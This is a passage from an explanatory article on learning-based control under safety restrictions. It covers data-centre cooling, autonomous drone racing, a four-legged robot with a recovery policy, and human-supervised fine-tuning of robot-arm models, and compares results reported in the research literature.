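| 4 | May | 15–18% | 14% |
| 6 | September | 16% | 16% |
| All | October–November | 21% | 20% |

When controlling four units, the learner achieved roughly three quarters of the saving it achieved with all of them, so the early restriction reduced the saving by about five or six percentage points. This estimate is rough because the conventional controllers ran in May and the full system in autumn. In separate tests at fixed times of day, though, savings also tended to grow as the learner took over more units.

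A likely reason is that a learner controlling only some of the units has fewer chances to spread the work across fans. Spreading the work saves power because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed and together use a quarter of the power. Google's operators had learned a similar lesson from their recommendation system, which tended to suggest spreading the cooling load over more equipment.

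The learner ran for over 2,000 hours in total and never violated a temperature or operating limit. The operator's caution seems reasonable, since the restriction lasted only months and an overheated room could have ended the project. Zhan and colleagues also compared methods on a small test system with 22 servers, where two other learning methods used little energy but let the air get too warm.

Zhan and colleagues had neither a simulator nor permission to experiment freely, so their learner had to start from the conventional controllers' records. A common way to make this safe is to penalize actions that differ from the recorded ones, but that can make a learner too conservative when the records are as narrow as these. They kept the penalty and added the physical assumption that the basic laws of motion are the same when time runs backwards. This extra prior knowledge made more policies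 usable, because the model's predictions became more reliable outside the recorded situations.

### Learned cooling in 2026

Meta went further than the others in keeping exploration out of the real data center. It trained its controller in a physics-based simulator because an online learner might overheat the servers or breach service requirements, according to its paper *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024). In a pilot that began in 2021, the controller cut the supply fans' energy use by 20% and water use by 4% on average, and temperatures stayed within specification.

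The learner set only the airflow, while the existing control system kept regulating temperature and humidity. Meta did not estimate how much a learner controlling all three might save. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that the company has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centres. Most of its newest AI data centres use liquid cooling instead.

Operators of liquid cooling systems have been overcautious in a different way, by overcooling the whole plant as a buffer against slow controllers. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells learned cooling control, says conventional controllers respond three to five minutes late when a large computing job starts, because they react only once the coolant warms up. Phaidra's controller reacts to the rise in electrical power instead, and the company claims that this cuts temperature overshoots by 75 to 80%. If the claim holds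 up, operators could drop this safety margin, run warmer water and save energy. Phaidra is now extending the system across the liquid-cooled fleet of CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company.

The savings figures are a poor basis for ranking these designs because Google compared its system with past performance, Luo and colleagues compared two controllers on similar days, and Meta's 20% applies only to fans. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save. There is also less evidence of lasting use than the number of publications might suggest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Luo and colleagues' work as two field experiments rather than a broad, durable rollout.

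Research on data center cooling gives some support for using hard limits rather than penalties. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a system that first imitated an existing controller and then corrected unsafe actions before carrying them out. It had far fewer temperature violations than a system that only penalized them in the reward, and it still saved substantial power.

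### Racing without a planned path

A cooling plant can give up a few per cent of its savings without much harm, but a racing drone that flies too cautiously will lose the race. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to fly a drone through a series of gates as fast as possible.

*Trajectory tracking* computes the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and then tries to keep the drone at the planned place at every moment. *Contouring control* also follows a planned path but adjusts its timing on the way. The third controller was a policy that learned without any planned path. Its reward at each step was

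$$r_k = \lVert g - p_{k-1}\rVert - \lVert g - p_k\rVert - b\,\lVert\omega_k\rVert,$$

where $g$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ is the drone's position and $\omega_k$ is its rate of rotation. The first two terms give the distance gained towards the gate, and the last is a small penalty for spinning, with $b = 0.01$. The policy also lost 10 points for a collision and gained 10 for finishing. Since later rewards count for less, covering the distance sooner scores higher.

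All three controllers relied on the same simple model of the drone. The table shows the average lap time and the share of successful attempts.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

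A plan for the fastest flight uses all the available thrust, so a real drone that falls slightly behind has no reserve power to catch up. Earlier teams made the planners reliable on real drones by being more cautious. One team capped the thrust below what the motors could deliver and completed every attempt, but needed 6.12 seconds per lap. Another had an expert tune contouring control by hand at the track and reached 5.8 seconds.

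These laps are 14% and 8% slower than the learned policy's 5.35 seconds. The thrust cap resembles the cautious designer's speed cap in the wall example, but it accounts for only part of the gap, because the controllers differ too.

Song and colleagues then asked why the learned policy did better. To test whether reinforcement learning is simply a stronger method of optimization, they trained a policy to follow the same planned trajectory as the conventional controller. This policy followed the plan less accurately than the controller did, and both failed in the realistic simulator. A policy trained with the same algorithm but rewarded for progress passed every gate there, even though they had not randomized the simulator during training.

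"Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing" attributes reinforcement learning's advantage over optimal control to the goal being optimized rather than the algorithm. It argues that planning a path first and then tracking it "limits the range of behaviors that can be expressed by the controller". When a gust or a weak battery pushes a drone off its path, the best response may be a new route to the gate. A tracking controller treats that route as an error, much as MPML penalized Leo for useful movements that MPML's model did not predict.

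The argument depends on the model being wrong. In the simple simulator, successful laps with the planners were slightly faster than the learned policy's, so following a plan made the planners less reliable rather than slower. The experiments show that a plan made with an inaccurate model is a harmful restriction when the drone has no margin for error, but they do not show that every planner must fail.

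The policy didn't need to learn safely because it trained in simulation, where a crash brought a 10-point penalty but damaged no hardware. It trained for a few minutes on an ordinary workstation, then flew the real drone without further practice. Randomizing the simulated drone's thrust and drag helped prepare the policy for the real one. It still failed in 15% of attempts on the real drone, so this approach suits builders who can afford to lose a drone occasionally.

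Song and colleagues also built a more powerful drone and let the policy use its full thrust. The drone completed all 15 test laps, reached 108 km/h and outraced three professional pilots, including two international champions. A motion-capture system gave it nearly perfect position data, and it reacted with less delay than the pilots. Song and colleagues suggest that the accuracy of the data partly explains why the drone could fly so close to the gates. Better position data can thus replace some of a safety margin, but only where a suitable motion-capture system is installed.

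The result has held up since. *Race to Recovery* (2026), a review of research on racing and drifting, calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach to controlling vehicles at the limit of their handling.

### A recovery policy for a walking robot

A simulator helps less when a robot has to keep learning on real hardware. At Google, Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained a 12.7 kg four-legged robot on hardware, with a second policy ready to take over to prevent a fall (*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, 2022). SOOPER later switched between policies in a similar way on its race car.

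The learner controls the robot until its height, tilt, sideways speed or rate of roll crosses a threshold. A *recovery policy* then takes over and tries to bring the robot to a stable stop. Before handing control back, the system uses an approximate model to predict what the learner would do next. If the robot would soon cross a threshold again, the recovery policy keeps control.

The builders also supplied a model-based controller that worked out the motor torques, so the learner chose only features of the gait, such as stepping frequency and where to place the feet. This ruled out many movements, but it made the robot more stable and left the learner with less to search. Yang and colleagues thought the remaining choices still allowed a diverse set of gaits.

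They tested three tasks on the real robot. In the second, the robot had to walk with its left and right feet close together. The number of falls in the third task comes from *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022), a shorter account of the same work.

| Task | Practice | Falls | Result | Steps under the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient walking | 45 min | 0 | 34% less energy than the standard trot | 20% at first, almost none later |
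| Narrow gait | 29 min | 0 | Feet 41% closer together | 6.8% at first |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 min | 4 | Up to four jumps | 82.5% at first, 67.5% later |

The policy for the two-legged task had already trained in a simulator and could then make two jumps according to the paper, or one according to Yang. For the other two tasks, the robot learned from scratch, though with the recovery policy and the model-based controller in place. The contrast with Leo's thousands of simulated falls is large, but this robot had a much easier start because it had four legs and its own walking controller.

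Yang and colleagues measured the downside of caution in simulation, using the narrow gait. They varied how far ahead the system predicted before handing back control, and how soon the recovery policy took over. Recovery RL, an earlier method, uses a neural network to predict danger.

| Setting | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
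| Look-ahead of 0.16 s (default) | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| Look-ahead of 0.32 s | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Default look-ahead, speed thresholds halved | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Doubling the look-ahead prevented 39% of the falls and lowered the reward by 9%, which is within the margin of error. Halving the thresholds for sideways speed and roll prevented only 18% of the falls, also within the margin of error, and lowered the reward by 57%. A designer who compared only the numbers of falls would not notice how much more the stricter thresholds lowered the reward.

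The look-ahead takes effect only after the robot gets into difficulty, so it does not interfere with ordinary exploration. The lower thresholds interrupt the learner much earlier, probably during sideways movements it needs to master a narrow gait. Recovery RL had the most falls and a low reward even though its recovery policy intervened by far the most often, so frequent intervention evidently does not make a robot safe if it comes at the wrong moments.

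The look-ahead took too much computing time on the real robot, so Yang and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule that kept the recovery policy in control for one second. The hardware trials therefore did not test the most promising setting from the simulations. They also did not measure how much the recovery policy reduced reward. With most of the rival methods, the robot fell before it had collected enough data for even one update. Recovery RL avoided falls at first, but it used its recovery policy for 75.6% of the steps.

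Takeovers by the recovery policy can also distort what the robot learns. *SafeExplorer* (2026) points out that they bias the estimate of how the learner should change its policy, a problem that earlier work on training legged robots in the real world had not addressed. The data measure how well two policies perform together, but the designer may want one that works alone. Yang and colleagues treated the recovery policy as part of the environment and subtracted a point whenever it acted, which encouraged the learner to manage without it. On two legs, the robot still needed the recovery policy for two thirds of its steps at the end of training. *SafeExplorer* corrects the estimate but still requires a pretrained recovery policy and a safe region of a suitable size for each environment.

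### Large robot policies under human supervision

A large vision-language-action model can perform many robot-arm tasks roughly, but it often fails when a plug or screw has to fit to within a millimetre. Free exploration could fix that in principle, but on a real robot it would take too long and cause too much wear.

In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) froze a large model and trained a small network to refine the robot movements that the large model proposed. The small network receives a short sequence of these movements and outputs its own version, with a penalty for straying from the original. Unlike a bound on residual corrections, this penalty rules out no movement, though it can change which one scores best. During practice, a person could take control of the robot, and a supervisor marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

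After a few minutes to a few hours of practice, the robots became up to three times faster at the hardest part of the tasks. The success rate for inserting a screw rose from 20% to 65%. On one step the policy became faster than human experts controlling the robot remotely, so staying close to a model trained on human demonstrations did not limit it to human speed.

Other teams use human help in different ways:

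- *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raised success on four tasks from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. Human interventions made learning 50% more sample-efficient.
- In *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (2025), people corrected the robot both by speaking to it and by guiding it. It reached 100% success on several tasks within 101 minutes.
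- *π∗0.6* (2025) retrained the whole large model on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. Xu and colleagues report that this more than doubled the rate at which robots completed long tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry.

A person who can step in is both a safety filter and a teacher. Human judgement may also be more permissive than a written rule, because someone watching can let an odd but harmless movement continue, much as the building managers could recognise an acceptable situation without being able to define it. But supervision takes labour, and a nervous supervisor may interrupt a good strategy before it can work.

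Human intervention is not always necessary. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a small network that edits the actions of a large model. With at most ten minutes of robot data per task and no human intervention during training, average success rose from 42% to 97%. The small network had little left to learn because the large model already contained most of the relevant knowledge.

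These before-and-after figures show that robots can improve a great deal within such restrictions, but measuring how much the restrictions limit that improvement would take a comparison with a looser version. *BEE* (2026) comes close to such a comparison. Its learner stays near the human corrections where they are consistent and has more freedom where they vary. Padalkar used the same idea with demonstrations.

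*BEE* averaged a 91.2% success rate across three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5% for the method of Xu and colleagues with the same amount of practice. It also needed the fewest human interventions on all three real tasks. This suggests that an equally strong anchor everywhere can restrict a policy enough to hurt its performance, although other differences between the methods may account for part of the 34-point gap.
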